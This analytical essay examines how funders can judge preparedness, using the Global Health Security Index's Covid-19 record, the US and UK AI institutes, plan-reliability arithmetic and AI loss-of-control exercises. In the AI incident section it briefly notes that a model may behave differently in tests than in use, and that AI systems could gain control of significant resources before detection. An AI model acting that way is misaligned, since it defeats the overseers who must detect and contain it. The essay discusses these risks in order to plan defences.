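A proxy usually becomes less informative once people have something to gain from a good score. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. In an invented example, 40 of 100 agencies could handle an emergency. Thirty of those 40 have a written plan, and so do 10 of the other 60. A plan is a useful sign, because 75% of the agencies that have one are capable. The government then makes a plan a condition of funding, and all 100 agencies produce one. Now only 40% of the agencies with a plan are capable, and the funder can no longer use plans to tell which ones they are. No agency has become worse, and a few may have learned something by writing their plans.

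Funders create the same problem when they treat a grantee's later fundraising as a sign of impact, because grantees can get better at fundraising instead of increasing their impact. Another common proxy is whether an agency has held an exercise, but its value depends on how demanding the exercise was.

Measures of capability are harder to game, but an agency can still rehearse for a test if it knows the date and format. Even results from a real event can mislead if the agency being judged supplies the figures. The most durable measures are those where faking a good result takes about as much effort as building the capacity. For example, an agency that answers every test call at three in the morning has a working night line, even if it set up the line only to pass the test.

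### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

Most preparedness measures are never tested by the event they were designed for, but the Global Health Security Index was tested almost immediately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, at about the time the virus that causes Covid-19 began to circulate.

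The Index uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. Its 37 indicators fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding rapidly, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions such as government effectiveness. The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2.

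Early evidence for the Index came mostly from diseases that countries deal with every year, which place different demands on them than a new pandemic does. Boyd, Wilson and Nelson's *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* found that communicable diseases caused a smaller share of all deaths in countries with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.56.

Boyd and colleagues also found that countries that had received American money for health security scored 6.0 points higher than similar countries that had not. The scores don't show whether the money bought real capacity or paid for the laws and plans that the Index counts.

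#### Why high scorers first seemed to do badly

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared two such scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was +0.31 for the Global Health Security Index and +0.37 for the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. The two scores agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.82, which could seem reassuring but didn't mean that either score predicted fewer deaths.

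Other researchers also found that countries with high scores did worse. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) lists six analyses from March to October 2020, all with this result. As late as October 2022, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues) reported that, according to most published assessments, the Index had failed its first real test.

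Timing was part of the explanation. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries and found that the correlation between the Index and reported Covid-19 deaths per head fell from +0.52 in July 2020 to none at the end of that year, then to −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares the early studies to judging castles by whether they have fallen, when the invaders have not yet reached some of them. Likewise, a country that has avoided a serious AI incident may have good defences, or it may not have faced much of a threat.

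Differences in how countries count deaths also distorted the early comparisons, which partly measured how well each country counted. Countries with strong health systems tend to test more people and record more causes of death, so they report a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. In countries with weak systems, the true death toll has often been 50 to 100 times the official one.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes beyond those expected in a normal year. Age is harder to account for. Covid-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and richer countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores. Age is therefore a confounder, a factor that is correlated with the measure and also affects the outcome, and it made high-scoring countries look worse than they were.

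Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each of its age groups had died of Covid-19 at the same rate as in the United States. As an invented example, suppose the American rate was 0.1% for people under 65 and 1% for older people. In a country of 10 million, the expected deaths would be 14,500 if 5% of people were older and 28,000 if 20% were. If two such countries each had 20,000 excess deaths, their unadjusted death rates would be identical, but the ratio would be 1.38 for the younger country and 0.71 for the older one, which would have done much better given the ages of its people.

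Before the adjustment, the correlation between the Index and excess mortality was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. The link remained when Ledesma and colleagues took income into account. The square of the correlation is about 0.15, so the scores account statistically for about 15% of the variation in excess mortality between countries.

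A later study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), separated the two corrections. It accounted for income throughout and measured deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case. Each additional 10% on the Index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. Correcting for missing data changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer. The last result was borderline distinguishable from no effect, and the first two were not.

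There are good reasons not to treat the 2023 result as a vindication of the Index. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. They argue that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back the original problem. They may be right, but the main result then depends on which model of the death toll is correct. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on the Index.

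The study mainly used the 2021 edition, which appeared after the pandemic had begun and so could not strictly have predicted it, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

#### What islands and wealth do to the comparison

Islands also distort the comparison. Many small islands have low preparedness scores, but they could close their borders, and several kept the virus out for a long time. They averaged about 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, far fewer than other places. Analyzing them together with all other countries makes preparedness look less useful.

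Across non-island jurisdictions, the correlation between the Index and age-adjusted excess mortality was −0.53, and a link remained after adjustment for income and political corruption. Across islands, the correlation was −0.17, which could easily be chance. The Index did not score the ability to keep a disease out of the country, which mattered more for islands than most of what it did score.

Age, poor counting and island geography all hid a link between preparedness and survival, but wealth can create one even where preparedness has no effect. Rich countries can afford the laboratories, laws and plans that earn a high score. They also have healthier people, better hospitals and governments that can pay workers to stay at home. In Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, income per head predicted excess deaths slightly better than the Index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69 respectively.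 *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found a similar rank correlation with income, −0.69, in another selection of countries.

Suppose ten rich countries each score about 60 and lose 50 people per 100,000, while ten poor ones each score about 45 and lose 150. Within each group, small differences in score make no difference to deaths, but across all twenty countries, higher scores go with far fewer deaths. A poor country that raised its score to 60 by passing laws and publishing plans would still lose 150 people per 100,000.

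The usual way to check for this is to compare countries of similar wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, did so with 59 countries that had complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. They estimated expected deaths from each country's pre-pandemic trend. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the link weakened, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group. The advanced economies averaged 58 points and the emerging ones 47, so much of the original link came from the gap between the groups.

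Jang and colleagues conclude that the Index indicates a country's general institutional strength better than it predicts deaths among similar countries. This seems the best reading of the evidence, though it does not show that preparedness was useless. They split 59 countries into two groups, which left fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each and made a real effect harder to detect. Their sample also leaned towards richer countries. The studies that found a link after adjusting for income covered far more countries, including many poor ones, and a score can distinguish between very different countries but not similar ones.

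The United States, the clearest example, had the highest score in the world, but Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries in their study had lower death ratios. They partly blame differing state policies, rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. The country had many of the capacities it needed but used them badly. Goldschmidt argues that a preparedness score can be valid only if it also forecasts what governments will choose to do, and doubts that any score could.

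### Which parts of the Index went with fewer deaths

Ledesma and colleagues also reported results for individual indicators. The table gives some that correspond to the levels of measure above. The last column shows how the death ratio changed with each additional 5 points on the indicator, after they adjusted for income, with the uncertainty range in brackets.

| Indicator | Correlation with the death ratio | Change per 5 points, adjusted for income |
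|---|---|---|
| Financing | −0.06 | −0.07 (−0.17 to 0.02) |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.04) |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.10) |

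Government effectiveness, which is not specific to disease, predicted deaths better than the whole Index did. The indicators that look most like preparedness, such as having a plan and practising it, did much worse, and for most of them the uncertainty range includes no effect. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found in 2021 that only two of the six categories, early detection and the risk environment, had a clear link with excess deaths.

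Plans and exercises may still help, because even something useful will show a weak correlation if it is measured crudely. The Index relies on public documents, so it probably cannot distinguish a demanding exercise from a token one. The correlation for a national plan is almost twice that for exercises, but the order reverses in the column that takes income into account, and neither figure is precise.

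Funders cannot always improve the traits that predict good performance. If effective governments handle emergencies well, a funder can use that to judge where a project is likely to succeed. But a grant may not make a government more effective, and a specialised AI team may not perform well inside a government that ignores it.

### Government AI institutes

Researchers could compare some 180 countries during Covid-19. There are far fewer government AI institutes, mostly in rich countries, and no emergency has tested them all. The Index was least informative in comparisons of this kind. A ranking of institutes by budget or publications would therefore deserve little trust, but a funder can still use the levels of measure to see what evidence exists about each institute.

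The US centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The British government announced a further £120 million ($161 million) for its institute in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

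| Kind of evidence | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $10 million a year; staff departures; no permanent director | About eight times the US budget, with more to come; a record of attracting technical staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary cooperation from companies | Voluntary cooperation from companies |
| Outputs | Has stopped publishing its research | Research papers and testing tools that other organisations use |
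| Demonstrated capability | Hard for outsiders to judge without current reports | Dozens of vulnerabilities found before models were released |
| Links to decision-makers | Informal reporting to a White House office | A vice-chair who also advises the government's AI Taskforce |

#### The US centre

The centre's leadership has been unstable. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head. By November the centre still had no permanent director. The Covid-19 results suggest that this sort of weakness could matter more than a small budget, since the United States had plenty of specialised capacity in 2020 but lacked coordination.

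Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre may be doing less work, or it may be sharing the same work privately with officials. Anyone who judged it by its publications would see a collapse in either case. Similarly, anyone who judged countries by reported deaths in 2020 was partly judging how well they recorded deaths.

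Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff might alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others hope the arrangement will bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, so a funder should watch whether the centre's warnings, including unwelcome ones, change decisions.

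The centre's legal position may improve. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a US House committee had advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Such a law would make it harder for a later administration to close it, but legal status alone does not supply experienced testers or make a company hand over a model.

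#### The UK institute

The UK institute has the stronger public record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective". They report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release, that safety organisations around the world use its tools, and that it has brought top technical people into government for less than they could earn elsewhere. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

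These achievements are evidence of different things. Imitation by other countries shows that the institute has a good reputation, which is weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency, since British pandemic planning also had an excellent reputation in 2019. Safety organisations' use of its tools is better evidence, because they would have little reason to keep using tools that did not work. The vulnerabilities it has found are the best evidence, because they show that the team can find faults in real systems.

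Even so, "dozens" is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults the team missed. A rising count could mean better testers or worse models. One solution is to plant known faults in a model and see how many the testers find. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75%, along with 60 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 80 of them and the team missed about 20. Real faults may well be harder to find, in which case the team missed more. A funder would also need to know whether the developer would have found the same faults itself.

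The institute's main weakness is its access to models, which it has no legal power to compel. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its way of working has been under threat because it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Past access may also overstate the access it would have in a crisis, because a developer has much more reason to refuse a test when its model may have done something alarming and a launch or lawsuit depends on the result than when the test is routine.

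The AI Security Institute seems to have a route to people who can act. In September 2026 the government announced that the institute's vice-chair would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November the Prime Minister's office published a letter from the institute to the Prime Minister. Appointments and letters are outputs, but they would become evidence of capability if a minister or a company changed a decision because of the institute's findings.

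### Proxies that might predict performance

No one has shown which measures predict how an AI institute performs in an emergency. But the health-department test and the Covid-19 studies suggest looking for measures that are close to the task, that an outsider can collect, and that vary between institutions of similar wealth. For an AI testing team, a funder could try:

- the time between receiving an unfamiliar model and giving officials a usable finding
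- the share of deliberately hidden faults that the team finds
- the share of requests for access that developers grant in full, with the refusals included
- the number of warnings that led a company or minister to change a decision, compared with the number of warnings given
- whether the team can still do the work when its two most experienced people are away

Teams can game all of these measures too. A team that wants to be fast can give officials vague findings, and one that wants every request granted can avoid asking for anything difficult. Using several measures together makes this harder, because the vague findings that improve the first measure would probably worsen the fourth. Changing the tests each year and keeping the results separate from decisions about the team's budget also help.

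Another kind of evidence is whether a team has handled an urgent problem outside its plans, since a team that has done so probably has general skills it could use again. In public health, Ledesma and colleagues suggest that countries' routine immunisation systems gave them a base for Covid-19 vaccination, although nobody had built those systems for that disease. Countries with stronger immunisation had slightly lower death ratios after adjustment for income.

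Success at an unplanned task should raise a funder's confidence in a team's general capacity more than success at a rehearsed one. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a team has general capacity and a 50% chance that it can only follow its plans. To use invented numbers, a team with general capacity has a 90% chance of passing a rehearsed test, and a team without it has a 70% chance. A pass then raises the funder's confidence from 50% to only 56%. If the chances of success at an unplanned task are 60% and 15%, success raises the funder's confidence from 50% to 80%, and failure lowers it to 32%.

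The UK's AI Security Institute built its way of working around access to companies' unreleased models, but it has also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to its website, two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither model existed when the government set up the institute, and the testing did not depend on developers' cooperation. This is some evidence that the institute's skills carry over to new systems. It is weaker evidence of how the institute would perform in an emergency, because here it could choose the question and take its time answering.

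Institutions also tend to publicise the unplanned tasks that went well. If a team received ten urgent requests, declined six, failed at three and succeeded at one, its annual report might describe only the success. A funder should therefore ask for a log of every urgent request that fell outside the team's plans, with the date, what the team did and who used the result.

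## Testing emergency plans before an emergency

A log of urgent requests shows how a team handled the problems that reached it, but not whether its whole emergency plan would work, because the team may never have used most of the plan. Brian Jackson suggested a way to find out in a 2008 RAND paper, the source of the previous section's health-department example. His method estimates response reliability, the probability that a response system delivers what its plan promises when it is needed.

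### Finding where a plan could break

Jackson illustrates the method with a city that plans to evacuate its residents by bus before a hurricane. The analysts first map the response by listing every task and what it depends on. Somebody has to choose collection points, tell the public where they are, find drivers and buses, get people aboard and take them somewhere safe. Organizing the map by task instead of by agency makes it easier to notice a task that each agency expects another to do.

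Next, the analysts list what could fail. The car park named as a collection point may now be a building site. Drivers may not turn up, perhaps because the storm has hit their own families. Some disabled residents may be unable to reach the buses.

Third, the analysts estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would matter, using records of past emergencies, exercises or expert judgement. Losing a collection point would slow the evacuation, but a flood at the only bus depot would stop it. Finally, they check for fallbacks, such as a second depot or staff experienced enough to improvise.

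If the city has one bus with a 20% chance of breaking down, the plan is at most 80% reliable. With more buses, its reliability also depends on how many people have to leave. Suppose there are four buses, each with an independent 20% chance of breaking down. If the city needs a quarter of the seats, enough buses will run 99.8% of the time. If it needs three quarters, enough will run 82% of the time, and if it needs all of them, only 41% of the time.

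In *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) draw reliability as a curve that falls as the emergency gets bigger. A funder who hears that a plan is 90% reliable should ask what size of emergency that figure applies to.

Jackson expects less precision than engineers get when they test machine parts. The method might place a plan in a "high" or "medium" category, but it probably couldn't show that extra training had raised the chance of success by a few percentage points. People can also work around a failure, so some plans are more reliable than a simple calculation suggests.

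### Why six good steps can make an unreliable plan

Suppose an emergency plan has six necessary steps, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Someone who tested each step separately would see six good results and could easily miss that the plan fails almost half the time.

The table compares this plan with one that has a single weak step. All the numbers are invented.

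| Plan | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|
| Six steps at 90% | 53% |
| Five steps at 95% and one at 60% | 46% |
| The same, with the five strong steps improved to 99% | 57% |
| Five steps at 95%, and an independent backup for the weak step that also works 60% of the time | 65% |

The average step in the second plan is 89% reliable, almost the same as in the first, but the second plan is much easier to improve. Adding an independent backup that also works 60% of the time would raise the weak step's reliability from 60% to 84%, because both attempts would fail only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Making the other five steps perfect would raise the whole plan's reliability only to 60%. Jackson makes the same point about evacuation, where spending more on training drivers may achieve nothing if the buses are likely to break down.

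These calculations assume that failures are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the weak step is reaching a minister by phone, and the backup is phoning the minister's deputy. If half the failures come from a fault in a phone network they share, the backup raises the step's chance of success to 75% instead of 84%, and the whole plan's to 58% instead of 65%. If every failure comes from the shared network, the backup adds nothing and the plan's chance of success stays at 46%.

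When every step must work, though, shared causes of failure make a plan more likely to succeed. If the same power cut caused every failure in the plan with six 90% steps, the steps would all work or all fail together, and the plan would succeed 90% of the time. A funder should therefore worry most about causes that could make both a step and its backup fail.

A harder problem is that the estimates may come from ordinary days. A big emergency tires staff, overloads phone lines and spreads false reports, so it can weaken every step at once. If each step drops from 90% to 80%, the chance that all six work falls from 53% to 26%.

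### What went wrong in 65 emergency responses

Jackson, Faith and Willis tried the method on a large release of chlorine gas. They modelled the response from the first alert to the treatment of victims and drew 24 "failure trees", diagrams that trace a breakdown to its possible causes. They identified more than 250 separate causes. To see which ones occur in practice, they searched 70 after-action reports, which agencies and investigators write after an emergency. The reports covered 65 responses to events such as chemical leaks, wildfires and storms. All but two of the reports described real events rather than exercises.

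They found 1,213 failures, including 60 that were only near misses or potential problems. A third involved running the emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate the response (216), or communications (184). Only 25 involved finding victims or medically treating and transporting them. The most common single failure, which occurred 56 times, was that responders lacked the equipment or training for the job.

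Many of the failures were mundane. When a chemical tank exploded in Taft, Louisiana, the director of the operations centre was on a fishing trip, and colleagues could not reach the director until about 8:45 in the morning. At a tanker fire in Arlington, Virginia, somebody told a stand-by supervisor to respond but did not say where. These failures matter for AI because a government's plan for an AI emergency would consist largely of coordination and communication, the tasks that failed most often.

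The RAND researchers also looked at how far a failure in one part of the response could spread. When they weighted failures by the number of other tasks that depended on each part, resource shortages rose nine places in the ranking and control of the site perimeter rose eight. Setting priorities by counting past failures would have put both too low.

The counts can't be treated as probabilities, however, because the researchers chose reports that were easy to obtain, and those reports varied widely in how many failures they described. One on Seattle's response to the 2001 Nisqually earthquake described 213 failures in 58 pages, while an 80-page report on an explosion in Mississippi described one. Seattle seems to have looked much harder for its own mistakes, so the counts probably exaggerate the difference in performance. The two people who classified the failures also disagreed often at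 first and had to settle on clearer rules.

Most reports did not explain what difference a failure had made, so the researchers could not calculate a reliability curve for chlorine. They suggest agencies could fix this by recording roughly how serious each problem was. It would also help to record successes, because 40 failures of communications equipment would be alarming in 50 attempts to use it but trivial in 50,000.

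The researchers looked more closely at one case, a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, in January 2005 that released between 40 and 60 tons of chlorine. Three reports on the response described 68 failures. The researchers judged almost 60% of these to be minor or negligible and just over 20% to be serious. Three of the failures could have ended the response. About two thirds of all the failures occurred at the start, which suggests that the first hours deserve more practice than the later stages.

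Nine people died at Graniteville, all within minutes of the crash. A perfect response would probably not have saved them, although it might have prevented some of the breathing problems that sent more than 550 people to hospital. A reliable plan is therefore not always valuable, because some harm happens before any response can begin.

### Applying the method to an AI emergency

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as cybersecurity teams do. Loss of control means that humans cannot direct or stop what AI systems are doing. A government can usefully divide the response into three tasks: escalating the incident to senior people, deciding what to do, and getting companies and agencies to contain it. This gives the six steps used in the arithmetic above.

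The table gives one possible failure, fallback and test for each step. The entries are illustrations.

| Step | What could fail | Fallback | A cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer notices a problem but tells nobody outside | A protected channel for the developer's staff | Submit a test report and time its arrival |
| Verify | Officials have only the developer's account | An outside team with access agreed in advance | Give the team an invented incident file and one day |
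| Escalate | Officials cannot agree whether it is an emergency | An official who may call a meeting before they agree | Call the duty officer on a public holiday |
| Decide | The minister is unreachable or unsure of the law | A deputy with written authority | Hold a rehearsal with the minister absent |
| Contain | A data-centre operator doubts that the caller has authority | Named contacts and agreed ways to confirm an order | Ask operators to confirm a test message |
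| Recover | A hospital cannot work without the AI service | Manual procedures | Run one department by hand for a day |

The 2025 RAND study by Somani and colleagues suggests that the early steps are weak. Governments and developers do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, clear escalation procedures with regular exercises, and safe ways for developers' staff to report concerns. They also want governments to consider making incident reports mandatory.

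Detection and verification can also fail for the same reason. If a company's monitoring misses an incident and officials then check using the same company's records, they will probably miss it too. A government could pay for both steps and gain little more than it would from one. An outside evaluation team is a safeguard only if it has its own source of information.

Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, and adds that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to notice than small ones. This is plausible, but an incident may become obvious only when it is too late to stop. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Poor detection therefore makes later steps less reliable, even if someone eventually notices the emergency.

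A step in an emergency plan can also fail because it takes too long. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the deadlines for reporting incidents in several jurisdictions. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer could meet these deadlines and still report too late to affect the outcome. The rules should help officials learn from incidents, but a plan for a fast-moving emergency also needs a phone line that someone answers immediately.

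### Plans in China, Australia and the United States

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They also cover preparing for an emergency, watching for warning signs, responding, and recovering.

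Zhang and colleagues think much of the technical detail is still missing. China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and security failures, not catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers commit in advance to testing for dangerous abilities and to adopting set safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. This would strengthen the first two phases but do much less for response and recovery. Their interest is in prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

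Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, relies on the country's existing crisis arrangements. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* (Open Forum, first published in The Strategist), Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that officials would probably fall back on the plan for cyber incidents. That plan covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If an AI system coached someone through making a biological weapon, none of those would have failed. The cyber plan could therefore put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts.

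Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI crisis plan that establishes who can authorise what. The government would get to know AI developers, data-centre operators and safety experts before a crisis, and rehearse with them. Many of these companies are abroad, so the plan would also need contacts in other governments, especially the United States. The proposal is strongest on escalation and decision-making. Its main risk is officials wasting time arguing over whether an attack that used AI falls under the AI plan or the cyber plan. A joint team for the first few hours would be a sensible fallback.

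In the United States, the hotline and forecasting unit that Wasil and colleagues proposed would mainly improve detection and escalation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends making policymakers more aware of the risks and able to respond quickly, because nobody knows which scenario will occur. The Future Society pointed out that no federal plan covers the response to a dangerous system.

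China therefore seems to be the only one of the three with national guidelines specifically for AI emergencies by late 2026. But written guidelines are weak evidence of how officials and companies would perform. Australia's general crisis system might work better in practice if its staff use it often, even though it fits AI badly on paper.

Researchers have also written several general frameworks for loss of control. Gruetzemacher lists work from RAND, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These frameworks define loss of control differently, and Gruetzemacher's definition is narrower than most because it covers only catastrophes. Two governments that adopted different frameworks could receive the same warning and disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

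### What different exercises can show

The cheapest way to rehearse a plan is to discuss it in a tabletop exercise. In a functional drill, staff carry out one part of the response, such as assembling an emergency committee. In an unannounced test, they do the same without warning. In a full-scale exercise, all the organisations act out the response together.

| Exercise | What it is good at finding | What it is likely to miss |
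|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in the plan and disputes about who decides | Dead phone lines, absent staff and slow work |
| Functional drill | Whether staff can do a task, and how long it takes | Failures that begin in other parts of the response |
| Unannounced test | Whether the system works on an ordinary day | Whether staff could cope for a week |
| Full-scale exercise | Failures where one organisation depends on another | Rare failures, because few organisations can afford to repeat it |

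The main lesson of *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) is that the design of an exercise limits what anyone can learn from it. Organisers of a tabletop exercise often write a clear story so that the discussion runs smoothly. Real emergencies produce confusing and false reports, and an exercise without them cannot show whether they would mislead officials. Handling the invented crisis well is no evidence of how officials would cope with failures that the organisers left out.

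Organisers can also force a failure, for instance by announcing that the phones have stopped working. This shows how well people adapt but not how often the phones would fail. An exercise that overwhelms participants is good at exposing the weakest part of a system, but its results may not apply to smaller emergencies. For example, a system that fails to feed ten times as many people as planned might feed the planned number easily.

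There is little evidence that doing well in an exercise predicts doing well in a later emergency. The studies that Jackson and McKay discuss indicate that exercises can reveal issues a plan has overlooked, and that tests before and after training exercises can show that participants learned something. But Jackson and McKay find that when organisers use an exercise to judge preparedness, it is often unclear how much the exercise has demonstrated. The Covid-19 results in the previous section are consistent with this, since countries' scores for exercising their plans had little connection with their death rates.

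Each exercise provides only one observation of whether a step works. A step that works only 60% of the time will pass one test more often than not, but it will pass five independent tests in a row only 8% of the time. Five surprise phone calls take little time, but five full-scale exercises could take a decade. Even with phone calls, it would take well over a hundred to reliably distinguish a step that works 90% of the time from one that works 95% of the time.

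It therefore makes sense to test simple steps often and without warning, and to save expensive exercises for testing how those steps work together. Jackson and McKay recommend combining results from a whole programme of exercises and from real incidents. If the same failure appears in a tabletop exercise about terrorism and in a hurricane drill, it will probably appear in an AI emergency too. A funder can ask for each exercise's list of failures and check whether the next exercise tested the fixes.

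### What AI exercises have tested

Most publicly described AI exercises are discussions, and they mainly test how people coordinate and make decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one that the think tank held in Washington that April. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence.

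The teams had to judge whether the intelligence was true, coordinate with one another and choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The exercise was a good way to find such gaps, but without a plan it could not test whether one would work reliably. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every possible threat. That is a reasonable concern, but an incomplete plan can still establish who answers the phone and who can call a meeting.

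The institute used what it learned to guide its research on loss of control. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who had helped run the simulation, later published a report on warning signs with two colleagues (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*). An exercise that leads to research on one of the hardest questions it raised is useful, even if it proves little about readiness.

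*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results from an exercise that RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

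The exercise exposed weaknesses in several of the six steps. Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They could not check the developer's account of the risks and had to rely on what it chose to share. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

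These problems came up in all three countries, which suggests they aren't specific to one government. But all three groups faced the same scenario, so the sessions are not three independent tests. The organisers chose in advance to give the developer state backing, so the exercise can't show how often a real government would face that conflict. The argument over thresholds is stronger evidence, because it matches the gap that Somani and colleagues had already found in their research.

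RAND also runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants simulate a meeting of the most senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an acute crisis. This is useful practice for the decision step, but the exercise begins after the news has reached senior officials. A government could do well at it and still fail in a real emergency because nobody read the first warning.

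In October 2026, Curi reported on companies' rehearsals for a political backlash. The rehearsals focused on educating members of Congress before any disaster, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. Such planning might lead to better laws, but it does not test how quickly anyone could restore banking, power or water after an attack.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, so the company may also rehearse technical and safety responses. Anthropic declined to comment. A funder or regulator could ask both companies for the parts of their exercises that concern public safety: how long staff took to alert the authorities, whether they reached the banks and utilities at risk, and what they changed afterwards.

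## When a claim of robustness cannot be shown wrong

An exercise can count against a plan only if the plan's supporters have said what failure would look like. Suppose a government funds an AI emergency office for ten years. If the years are calm, its director says the work succeeded. If there is a disaster, the director says the office needed more money. If something happens that nobody planned for, the director says it shows the value of general capacity. These cases cover nearly everything that could happen, so almost nothing can count against the office.

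The objection is that the director's claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Any of the explanations could be true, since good preparation sometimes does make a danger look small and an office can fail for lack of money, but the director picks one after seeing what happened. The argument from unequal costs can be misused in the same way, because a quiet decade would not disprove "better safe than sorry".

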